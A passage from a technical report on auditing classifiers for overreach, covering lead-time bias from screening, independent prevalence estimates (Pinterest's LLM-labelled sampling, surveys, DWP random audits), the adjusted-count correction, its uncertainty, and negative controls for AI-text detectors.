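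Figures that cover a whole year can mix the first sweep of accounts with later removals. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the ban's first year. In the first survey, 23.5% of children had an Instagram account that they had used in the past 12 months, and 14.7% had a Facebook account that they had used in that period, which would be about 955,000 child-platform pairs nationally. That is about 1.6 removals per pair, but a child who signs up again after a removal can be counted more than once, and other children signed up for the first time during the year. The auditor would need Meta to separate the first sweep from later removals and to link accounts that belong to the same child.

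Cancer researchers have studied this problem in detail because a screening programme also begins with a first sweep, and they want to know how much overdiagnosis screening causes. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* defines lead time as the interval between a diagnosis by screening and the date when symptoms would have led to one. If the patient would have died before that date, the cancer is overdiagnosed. An overdiagnosed cancer is real cancer, so it isn't a false positive. It is closer to a case that meets a too-broad rule's definition but would never have caused trouble.

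Many studies estimate overdiagnosis from excess incidence, the extra cancers diagnosed in a screened group compared with an unscreened one. Some of these cancers would have appeared later anyway. *Empirical Estimation of Overdiagnosis in Trials and Population Studies* (Gulati, Feuer and Etzioni, 2016) describes a hypothetical trial with 50,000 people in each group. Each year, 100 in every 100,000 people develop a cancer that screening could detect before it causes symptoms, and this symptom-free stage lasts up to six years.

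That gives 50 new cancers a year in each group. If the symptomless stage lasts three years on average, about 150 undetected cancers exist at any moment, because the number present equals the number of new cases per year times the average duration. In the hypothetical trial, screening catches half of the cancers present, so the first round would find about 75. Without screening, symptoms would reveal about 50 in a year. The first round would therefore find 50% more cancers than are normally diagnosed in a year, even if none is overdiagnosed. A perfect test would find all 150, three times the yearly number.

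This effect can last for decades. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* models a British population in which women have a screening test every two years from age 50 to 69, and assumes that screening only brings diagnoses forward. After 20 years, the screened age group still has 37% more diagnosed cancers than it would have had without screening. Ten years after the programme stops, the excess is still 15%. It disappears only if the comparison also includes women up to ten years past the upper screening age. A cancer that screening finds at 68 might otherwise have caused symptoms at 73, so the offsetting drop in diagnoses occurs in an older age group.

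In real data, correcting for lead time can greatly change the estimate of overdiagnosis. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* used individual screening histories from Italy, about five years after a programme started. Among women aged 50 to 74, the excess incidence was 36.2% before correction and 4.6% after. In Sweden, the excess among women in their fifties was 69% before correction. A simpler adjustment reduced this to 54%. *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* reduces it to 39%, but describes the result as "a rough approximation". An earlier study by Jonsson and colleagues found that correcting for lead time made very little difference. It seems clear that raw excess incidence is a bad measure of overdiagnosis, but researchers disagree about how much excess remains after correction.

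### Conditions for a fair comparison

A randomised trial with an unscreened control group can give an unbiased estimate of cancer overdiagnosis, but only with the right measure and enough follow-up. In *Conditions for valid empirical estimates of cancer overdiagnosis in randomized trials*, Gulati, Feuer and Etzioni (2016) work out which measure suits each trial design.

If screening stops after some years, researchers should compare the cumulative number of cancers in the screened and control groups. Cancers that screening would have found early in the control group eventually cause symptoms, so that group's total catches up except for the overdiagnosed cases.

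If screening continues, the comparison should use the number of people diagnosed in each year. Each round brings some diagnoses forward from later years, but earlier rounds have already removed a similar number from the current year, so the two effects cancel. The cumulative count stays biased because it always includes people recently diagnosed early whose counterparts in the control group have not been diagnosed yet.

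In both designs, researchers must wait until the screening pattern has stabilised, and then wait for as long as the longest symptomless stage lasts, which would add six years in the hypothetical trial. Gulati and colleagues found that no trial or population comparison meets these conditions automatically.

Comparisons across a whole population are also difficult because, once nearly everyone has access to screening, nobody can observe how many cancers there would have been without it. Researchers often estimate this number by extending the trend from earlier years, but The Cancer Letter's *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard* (2019) warns that such figures may be "guesstimates" that nobody can verify.

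A classifier audit faces the same difficulty if the outside figure counts cases that come to light each year, for example through complaints or police reports. The auditor then has to allow for the backlog. A survey of how many underage accounts exist measures the stock directly, so the auditor can compare it with the first sweep without waiting.

Suppose a bank learns of 1,000 fraudulent accounts a year from victims, who take two years on average to notice and never more than four. About 2,000 undiscovered fraudulent accounts then exist at any time. If the bank installs a classifier that flags 3,000 accounts in its first year, every flag could be correct, with 2,000 from the backlog and 1,000 new. By the sixth year that backlog is gone, so if the classifier still flags 3,000 accounts and fraud has not increased, about 2,000 of that year's flags must be errors or fraudulent accounts that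 no victim would ever have reported.

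## Getting a prevalence estimate that does not depend on the classifier

The bank's fraud figure is an independent prevalence estimate because it came from victims, who would have complained whether or not the bank had a classifier. The figure may contain errors, but they don't come from the classifier under audit or from records that its flags produced. If the bank had instead estimated fraud by counting the accounts its classifier closed, the estimate would have matched the flag volume exactly, no matter how many honest customers had lost their accounts.

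An auditor can get a prevalence figure from four main kinds of source:

| Source | Cost | Usual bias | How it can depend on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled random sample | High if cases are rare | Labelling mistakes inflate rare classes | A similar model supplies the labels, or the sample leaves out items the classifier removed |
| Survey | Moderate | False reports inflate rare traits, and concealment shrinks common ones | Seldom does |
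| Official random audit | Very high, but the state has already paid | Follows the agency's own definition | The agency may skip cases it is already investigating |
| Administrative count, such as convictions or complaints | Very low | Misses undetected cases | Flags may start the investigations that fill the records |

The direction of the bias in a prevalence estimate matters as much as its size. An estimate that is too high makes the classifier look better than it is, so an auditor who still finds too many flags can rely on that finding. An estimate that is too low can make correct flags look false.

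### How many items a random sample needs

The most direct method is to draw items at random and have people label them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random items contain about 10 cases. If reviewers find 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of cases found, not on the number of items labelled. For a rare class, the margin of error as a share of the estimate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases. This gives the following sample sizes:

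| Margin of error, as a share of the estimate | Cases needed | Items to label at 1% prevalence | Items to label at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,400 | 384,000 |

At one minute per item, labelling 384,000 items would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time.

An audit of overreach can often use a much smaller sample, because the minimum number of false flags depends only on the upper end of the interval. If a classifier flags 0.5% of items, the sample with 10 cases in 10,000 shows that at least 63% of the flags are false. If it flags 0.15%, the same sample doesn't show that any of them are. If a sample of 10,000 items contains no cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 0.03%.

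### Pinterest's daily estimate

Platforms can reduce the number of labels they need by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this with a system that has run daily for more than a year.

It measures the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy:

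prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. An item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as an item with one.

Pinterest's enforcement models, which help it find content to act on, already give most items a risk score, sⱼ. The system samples items with probability proportional to Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε), where ε is a small positive number, so popular and risky items are more likely to enter the sample. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

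A large language model then labels each sampled item based on its text and images and a description of the policy, and gives a short reason for each label. Samples typically range from 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. The model's labels cost about 95% less than human labels.

Finally, the system corrects for having sampled some items more heavily than others, by dividing each item's contribution by its probability of being drawn, pᵢ:

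estimated prevalence = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

Using the enforcement model's scores in an independent prevalence measurement need not bias the result, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a million posts have equal numbers of views, and 1,000 of them violate the policy. The enforcement model gives high scores to 10,000 posts, including 800 of the violating ones. Reviewers label 5,000 of the high-scoring posts, or one in 2, and 5,000 of the rest, or one in 198.

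They can expect to find about 400 violations in the first group and one in the second. Each of the 400 stands for 2 posts and the other one stands for 198, so the estimated total is 998 violations, very close to the true number. Without the weights, 401 violations in 10,000 posts would give a prevalence estimate of 4%, forty times too high.

Now suppose the scores are worthless, so that high-scoring posts are no more likely than others to violate the policy. Reviewers would find about five violations in each group, and the weighted total would be 5 × 2 + 5 × 198 = 1,000. Bad scores make the estimate noisier but don't push it up or down on average. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the estimate.

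Relying too heavily on the scores also adds noise. In the example, the single low-scoring violation contributes a fifth of the estimate, and finding none or two instead of one would change the estimate by about 200. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power in the simulation, a few items with tiny sampling probabilities dominated the results, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide.

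Treating a high score as a label would bias the estimate. So would leaving out items with low or missing scores, since no weighting can recover violations that had no chance of entering the sample. Pinterest fills in missing scores, for example with the day's median, and ε keeps every item's sampling probability above zero. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within statistical error.

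The choice of population is a more serious problem for auditing flags. Pinterest samples only items that had at least one view that day, so its estimate leaves out anything the company removed before anyone saw it. Suppose users upload 1,000 violating posts, and a classifier correctly blocks 900 before publication. An estimate based on viewed posts would count only the other 100. Comparing 900 flags with 100 cases would then suggest that the classifier flags far too much, even though every flag was correct. The auditor would need to sample uploads before the classifier acts, or sample the blocked posts too.

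Outsiders can copy Pinterest's method but can't use its results, because the company keeps the absolute prevalence figures confidential.

### The labeller's own mistakes

The language model that labels the sample is also a classifier, so its errors distort measured prevalence just as the deployed classifier's errors distort its flag rate. If 1,000 out of a million views went to violating content, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would correctly count 900 of them and wrongly count 999 others. Measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost double the true 0.1%, and about half of the apparent violations would be false. False positives can distort the count far more than missed cases, which can lower it by at most 1,000.

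With these error rates, the labeller overstates any prevalence below about 1% and understates any above it. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller measures it as 0.19%. If a classifier flags 0.5% of views, at least 80% of its flags must be wrong, but the measured prevalence would imply a minimum of only 62%. If the classifier flags 0.19% of views, its flag volume would match the measured prevalence, and the comparison would show no excess.

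Before Pinterest starts publishing a measurement internally, it compares its labelling model's labels with majority votes of three human reviewers and with a "golden set" of items that policy experts have labelled. Afterwards, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically repeats the test on updated golden sets.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company also needs the experts. If ordinary reviewers agree with one another but not with the golden set, they are probably all making the same mistake. Tian and colleagues found that language models were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer but worse than the experts.

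Replacing one model with another could also change measured prevalence, even if users' posts stayed the same. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above.

An auditor who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them with the adjusted count, but measuring a very small false positive rate takes many expert labels. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the auditor needs about 30,000 items that experts have confirmed as harmless, and the labeller must classify all of them correctly. These items should come from the same weighted sample as the estimate, because the labeller may make more mistakes on popular or risky content than on a convenient test set. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction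 when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence.

### Why surveys overstate rare traits

Survey respondents in effect label themselves, so the same arithmetic applies to them. The best-known example is the estimate of how often Americans use guns in self-defence. *Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper on a national telephone survey, notes that estimates range from 108,000 uses a year in the National Crime Victimization Survey to 2.5 million in smaller telephone surveys. In 1997 David Hemenway of Harvard explained the high estimates as a false-positive problem, like the one doctors face when screening for a rare disease.

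The United States had about 190 million adults in the mid-1990s. If each incident involved a different person, 2.5 million incidents would mean that about 1.3% of adults had used a gun in self-defence that year, or about 66 people in a survey of 5,000. If the true figure was 108,000, the survey should find only about three. The other 63 reports would be false, which requires only 1.3% of the remaining respondents to answer wrongly. Some might describe something that happened two years earlier, and others might exaggerate a minor confrontation.

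Defenders of the high estimate reply that people also have reasons to hide such incidents, since many involve someone who possessed the gun illegally. This is plausible, but concealment can't offset the false reports if the true number is small. Even if all three real users kept quiet, 63 false reports would still produce an estimate of about 2.4 million. *Defensive Gun Uses* makes the same point about concealment.

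The argument shows that the 2.5 million figure is unreliable but doesn't prove that 108,000 is correct. In the crime survey, interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone reports being the victim of a crime, so fewer people can give a false report, but the survey can also miss real incidents. Hemenway also compared the high estimates with other evidence. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, the claim of many millions of uses a year was inconsistent with that evidence.

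For common traits, a few false reports barely change the estimate. In eSafety's first survey, 52.4% of children had their own social media account. If 1.3% of children without an account had wrongly claimed one, they would have added only about 0.6 percentage points. Concealment is the bigger danger for common traits, because it lowers the estimate and makes correct flags look excessive. For a trait as rare as defensive gun use, a survey can usually support a finding that the classifier overreaches but can't rule it out.

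### Official audits and administrative counts

Governments sometimes pay for random audits that no outside researcher could afford. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a random sample of welfare claims every year to estimate how many it pays incorrectly. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a specialist team reviewed 13,043 claims for the latest estimates, about 0.05% of the total. Interviews take 30 minutes to two hours, and claimants must provide evidence of their circumstances. Producing the statistics takes the equivalent of about 151 full-time staff, or one for every 86 claims. The National Audit Office then rechecks a random selection.

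DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 21% of claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, were overpaid. Because errors are so common, the sample of 3,998 Universal Credit claims gives a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. The share of money overpaid was much lower, at 8.5%, but an auditor checking a classifier that flags claims would need the share of claims.

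Even such a careful audit depends on its definitions. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects fraudulent intent, a much lower standard than a criminal court applies. It also initially records fraud when a claimant loses the benefit for not cooperating, though it later removes or sets aside some of these cases. This year it began removing the assumed fraud for people who reclaim Universal Credit and provide the missing evidence, which cut the previous year's estimate of Universal Credit fraud by £130 million.

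The audit is also not fully independent of enforcement, because reviewers drop claims from the sample if another part of DWP has recently reviewed them or plans to. They dropped 426 Universal Credit claims for this reason. If a classifier selects claims for review, the claims it flags will be under-represented in the sample. If all 426 had been overpaid, the estimate would have been about 29% instead of 21%. If none had been, it would have been about 19%. An auditor looking for false flags should use the 29% figure.

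The department also reviews claims that it selects as likely to be wrong, under a programme called Targeted Case Review. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims checked under this programme in 2024–25 were incorrect. In that year's random sample, 21% of Universal Credit claims were overpaid. If both sets of reviewers were equally thorough, the targeting did no better than random selection. But reviewers who demanded less evidence would have found fewer errors in the same claims, so the comparison doesn't show whether the targeting worked.

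Administrative counts, such as convictions or confirmed complaints, are much cheaper to collect but cover only cases that somebody detected. Suppose the social network with 20,000 flags and 5,000 fake accounts had confirmed only 1,000 fakes from user complaints. Using 1,000 as the total number of fakes would imply that at least 95% of flags were false, while the true total implies only that at least 75% were. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so scaling up the reports wouldn't be reliable either.

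If the confirmations are accurate, an administrative count is a lower limit on the number of cases. If there are fewer flags than confirmed cases, the classifier must have missed some cases, but having more flags than confirmed cases doesn't prove that any flags are false. DWP warns against comparing investigations or convictions directly with its fraud estimates.

### A test of independence

Before using any estimate, an auditor should check whether it shares labels, training data, definitions or enforcement records with the classifier. Here is how the test applies to three of the sources, assuming that the classifier in the DWP columns is a model that selects claims for investigation:

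| Does it share… | Pinterest's estimate | DWP's random audit | Fraud convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels? | No, a separate language model labels the sample | No, a separate team reviews claims | Yes, if investigators' findings train the classifier |
| Training data? | Probably little, since the labeller is a general-purpose model | No, people make the judgements | No, people make the judgements |
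| Definitions? | Yes, the company's policy | Depends on what the classifier targets | Usually not, since courts need stronger proof |
| Enforcement records? | Partly, since removed content gets no views | Partly, since it drops some claims under review | Yes, if flags decide whom DWP investigates |

Definitions are an exception, because the prevalence estimate and the flag volume must share one to be comparable. It should be the definition the operator announced. If the estimate instead uses the broader rule the classifier actually applies, a classifier that flags too much because its rule is too broad will appear to match prevalence.

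Shared training data is harder to rule out when a language model does the labelling. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models would.

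*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between companies as within one. Using a different kind of model may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and another type of automated judge were also correlated.

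Comparing totals depends on how many mistakes the labeller makes, regardless of whether the classifier makes the same ones. However, shared mistakes can mislead an auditor about the labeller's accuracy. If the labeller and the classifier both label satire as hate speech, their agreement will look like evidence that the labels are correct. A majority vote of similar models may repeat the error.

Checking a sample against human labels helps, but an average error rate can hide where the mistakes fall. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studied language models that label comments in online conversations, and found a bias that didn't show up in the models' agreement with human labels and remained after correcting for measured error rates. The paper recommends using the model to help choose which comments people label, then basing the result on those labels. An auditor could do the same by selecting items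 with Pinterest's sampling method and having human reviewers label them. If that raised the share of cases in the sample from 0.1% to 1%, 10,000 labels would yield about 100 cases instead of 10.

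## Correcting a flag count for known error rates

Pinterest can correct its labelling model's count because it has measured how often the model errs. The same correction works on any classifier whose error rates are known. It starts from the earlier formula for the flag rate:

f = rπ + φ(1 − π)

Subtracting φ from both sides gives f − φ = (r − φ)π, so:

π = (f − φ)/(r − φ)

If every account were genuine, the classifier would flag a share φ of them, which is its false positive rate. Replacing a genuine account with a fake one raises the chance of a flag from φ to r, the share of fakes the classifier catches. If the classifier flags a share f of all accounts, the share of fakes is therefore (f − φ) / (r − φ). In the original social network example, f is 2%, r is 80% and φ is 1.608%, so the formula gives the true prevalence of 0.5%.

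This is Rogan and Gladen's correction for medical tests. Forman derived it for classifiers and called it the adjusted count. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, credits Gart and Buck with a 1966 version.

Forman compared raw and adjusted counts on 21 text-classification tasks. When 20% of the test documents belonged to the target class, the raw count stayed below 20% even with extra training data, while the adjusted count reached it. With only 10 training examples of the target class, the adjusted count was also too low, presumably because 10 examples are too few to measure recall well.

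### Three sources of uncertainty

The adjusted count has three inputs, and an auditor usually has to estimate all of them from samples. A small error in f changes the result by 1/(r − φ) times that error. For recall the multiplier is −π/(r − φ), and for the false positive rate it is −(1 − π)/(r − φ). If the three samples are independent, squaring these effects and adding them gives the approximate variance of the estimate, a technique that statisticians call the delta method:

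variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m + (1 − π)²φ(1 − φ)/k] / (r − φ)²

Here n is the number of cases in the flag sample, m is the number of known true cases in the recall test, and k is the number of known non-cases in the false positive test.

When true cases are rare, π is close to zero and 1 − π close to one. Errors in recall then have little effect on the expected flag rate, while errors in the false positive rate change it by almost their full size. Suppose the network's classifier flags 2% of accounts, has 80% recall, and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 accounts known to be genuine. The measured φ is 1%, and the adjusted count is (2% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) = 1.27%.

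The exact 95% confidence interval for 10 in 1,000 is about 0.48% to 1.83%. Even if f and r are exactly right, the formula gives a prevalence of 1.9% at the lower limit and 0.2% at the upper limit, so the network's precision could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

If the flag rate came from a sample of 10,000 accounts and recall from 200 known fakes, the three sources would contribute very unequally:

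| Source | Sample | Standard error it contributes | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10,000 accounts | 0.18 percentage points | 17% |
| Recall | 200 known fakes | 0.05 percentage points | 1% |
| False positive rate | 1,000 known genuine accounts | 0.39 percentage points | 82% |

Finding more known fakes would barely improve the estimate here. The auditor would need to test about 15,500 genuine accounts to cut the false-positive rate's contribution to the uncertainty to 0.1 percentage points.

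The HIV example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. The corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The correction also becomes less reliable as its denominator, recall minus the false positive rate (φ), shrinks. If the two rates are equal, the classifier flags true cases no more often than others, and the flag rate contains no information about prevalence. If recall is 40% and φ is 30%, an error in the flag rate becomes ten times as large in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a small gap between the rates also magnifies any systematic difference between the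 test set and the population. With these measured rates, if φ is actually 32% in the population and true prevalence is 20%, the formula gives 36%.

Correcting counts for known error rates has recently become popular in work where language models grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Such intervals can be very wide. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used AI judges to estimate how often 17 language models agree with authoritarian statements. To calculate intervals, they repeatedly resampled both the models' answers and the human-labelled answers used to estimate the judges' error rates. For the Russian model GigaChat, the estimate for open-ended answers was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%.

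In Tasche's simulations, more accurate classifiers gave shorter intervals, and the plain adjusted count gave the longest intervals of the methods compared. Some of the better methods use the classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no flags, an approach the next section covers.

### Estimates below zero

The formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the flag rate is below the measured false positive rate. If the network flagged 0.9% of the accounts in a group and used its measured φ of 1%, the estimate for that group would be −0.13%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates occur often.

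Forman's solution was to replace negative counts with zero, and epidemiologists commonly do the same. This is sensible for a single figure, because prevalence can't be negative, but it biases averages upward. Suppose 100 groups of accounts contain no fakes, and chance puts half of the estimates at 0.4% and half at −0.4%. The average is correctly zero, but replacing the negative estimates with zero raises it to 0.2%. In an audit of overreach this favours the operator, so the auditor should average the estimates first and only then replace a negative result with zero.

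Averaging only removes errors that differ between groups. If all 100 estimates use a false positive rate from the same 1,000 accounts, an error in that rate shifts all of them in the same direction.

A strongly negative estimate is unlikely to be due to chance. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, states that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Edwards and colleagues note that this can happen when the validation data don't apply to the group being studied. The auditor should then look for a better false positive rate instead of reporting a prevalence of zero.

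Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several methods on almost a million simulated data sets. The traditional confidence intervals, most of which treat recall and the false positive rate as exactly known, contained the true prevalence too rarely. A Bayesian method and a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel both performed as intended. The Bayesian method never gives a negative estimate, because it considers only values between 0% and 100%. But if true prevalence is zero, its estimates will still be too high on average, as will those of any method that can't go below zero.

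### Checking an operator's claimed false positive rate

An auditor who already has an independent prevalence estimate can run the correction in reverse, using the earlier formula for φ:

φ = (f − rπ)/(1 − π)

The auditor can then compare the result with the operator's claimed false positive rate. If the network claims 1%, citing its test on 1,000 genuine accounts, that conflicts with the rates calculated earlier from an outside prevalence of 0.5%, which were 1.61% with 80% recall and 1.51% even with perfect recall.

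The outside study's 95% interval for prevalence went up to 0.92%. Even at that prevalence and with perfect recall, the false positive rate would be at least 1.09%, so the claim fails, though only narrowly. The network may still have made the claim honestly, because a classifier with a true false positive rate of 1.61% would wrongly flag 10 or fewer of 1,000 genuine accounts about 7% of the time. But at 1.61% rather than 1%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 6,000 more of the network's 995,000 genuine account holders.

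The check is circular if the prevalence figure comes from the operator's own adjusted count. Using its claimed 1% rate, the network would estimate a prevalence of 1.27%. An auditor who put 1.27% into the reversed formula would get back exactly 1%, so the claim would seem to pass.

### Negative controls

An auditor can measure the false positive rate more directly by running the classifier on a negative control, a set of cases that can't belong to the target class. Every flag in this set is a false positive, so the share of cases flagged is the false positive rate, and the auditor doesn't need to know recall.

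Writing from before capable language models existed is a convenient control for AI-text detectors. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) took false positive rates from scientific papers of 2020–2022 and used them to correct the flag rates for 2023–2025. It assumed that the detectors missed almost no AI-generated text, which simplifies the formula to (f − φ)/(1 − φ). The audit of NeurIPS 2026 described later also uses negative controls.

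If the detectors miss some AI-written papers, the simplified formula underestimates prevalence. With a flag rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 2% and recall of 70%, it gives 18%, while the full formula gives 26%. An audit of overreach that relies on the lower figure could wrongly conclude that a classifier flags too many papers.

The controls must not include text the classifier was trained on, since it may be unusually accurate on that text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI writing in mathematical texts, uses papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021 as controls but skips 2020, because most of the training data came from that year.

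The controls should also resemble the cases under audit. A detector that rarely flags old news articles may often flag old product listings, because repetitive wording can look machine-made. People's writing also changes over time, and some may pick up habits from the AI text they read. A false positive rate from 2021 is therefore only a guess at the rate in 2026, even for the same websites.

### AI-written text on the web

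*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used negative controls to estimate how many web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. Its sample was 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of text, from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026.

The team used two detectors. Open Pangram, a language model trained on labelled human and AI text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing English, because it caught just 15% of AI text in other languages. The team set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written text in standard test collections.

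The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as controls. AI had written very little of the web by then, so the team treated flags on those pages as false positives. Open Pangram's false positive rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones, far above the intended 1%. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages. Open Pangram's false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing.

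The rates also varied with the type of website and the length of the text:

| English-only pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

An auditor who measured Open Pangram's false positive rate on .edu pages and applied it to .com pages would underestimate the .com rate by more than half. With Binoculars, the auditor would overestimate the .com rate.

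Some control pages might have contained text from early language models such as GPT-2. To check, the team ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of Open Pangram, on 20,100 of the control pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, and Open Pangram had flagged neither of them, so nearly all of Open Pangram's flags were probably false.

Recall was harder to measure, because nobody knows which current web pages contain AI text. The team used labelled test collections and excluded any that a detector had trained on. Excluding those lowered Open Pangram's recall on fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have understated prevalence by about a fifth. Recall in other languages was only 36.3%, measured on text from 2023-era models.

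A Bayesian model then combined the flags with the error rates and weighted the results to match the whole archive. It estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages, 20.2% among bilingual pages and 17.0% among pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

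Open Pangram's raw flag rate on those 20,100 control pages was about 8%, although the true share was close to zero. In later years, the direction of the error probably depends on the language. If Open Pangram's recall were 72.5% and its false positive rates had stayed at their pre-2022 levels, it would flag about 27% of English-only pages and 37% of bilingual pages in August 2026. These raw rates would be too low for English-only pages and far too high for bilingual pages, and would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

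The choice of pages also affects the raw rate. Pew Research Center reported an uncorrected flag rate of 10% for English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13–19% if they included English pages with little or no text. Pew's figure is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

### Detectors that make the same mistakes

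The team's model assumes the two detectors make their errors independently. They do on human-written text, where both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English control pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance.

On AI-written text, however, the two detectors tend to miss the same cases. In a test collection of 2,891 AI-written English texts, each detector missed 27–28%. If those misses were independent, they would have overlapped on about 220 texts, but they overlapped on about 380. The model therefore overstates the evidence for human authorship when neither detector flags a page. Visokay and colleagues expect this to make their prevalence estimate too low, but have not measured by how much.

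Pangram 4's misses overlapped even more with Open Pangram's. It missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. The team left Pangram 4 out of the prevalence model because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

The estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram because the second detector, Binoculars, added less information than one might expect. Binoculars detected 34–73% of AI-written text in the test collections, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

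### What the controls leave open

Controls from before 2022 can't show how the error rates changed afterwards. If flags increase, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be wrongly flagging more human text. The main model allows each error rate to change once, after the control period. If the model allows no change in the error rates, its estimate for August 2026 is 27.7%, but it fits the data worse.

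In a smaller pilot, the team modeled the false positive rate as drifting continuously. The estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the model allowed, and the team could not tell from the data whether the rate had drifted or changed once. The published interval of 22.9–24.4% assumes a single change, so it greatly understates the overall uncertainty. A large increase since 2022 seems clear, but the current level is much less certain.

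An auditor testing a different AI-text detector on the same kind of pages could still use the study. To avoid overstating the number of false flags, the auditor should assume a prevalence of about 28%, near the top of these estimates. At that prevalence, if the detector flagged 40% of pages, at least 30% of its flags would be false. The study can't independently check Open Pangram, because Open Pangram's own flags produced most of the estimate. It isn't much better for checking Pangram 4, which misses too many of the same texts as Open Pangram.

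## Estimating prevalence from classifier scores when base rates change

Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The adjusted count uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on. Other estimators use the whole range of scores and usually get closer to the true prevalence. An operator accused of overreach might offer such an estimate as evidence of how many real cases exist, so an auditor needs to know what the estimate assumes.

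### Three ways a population can change

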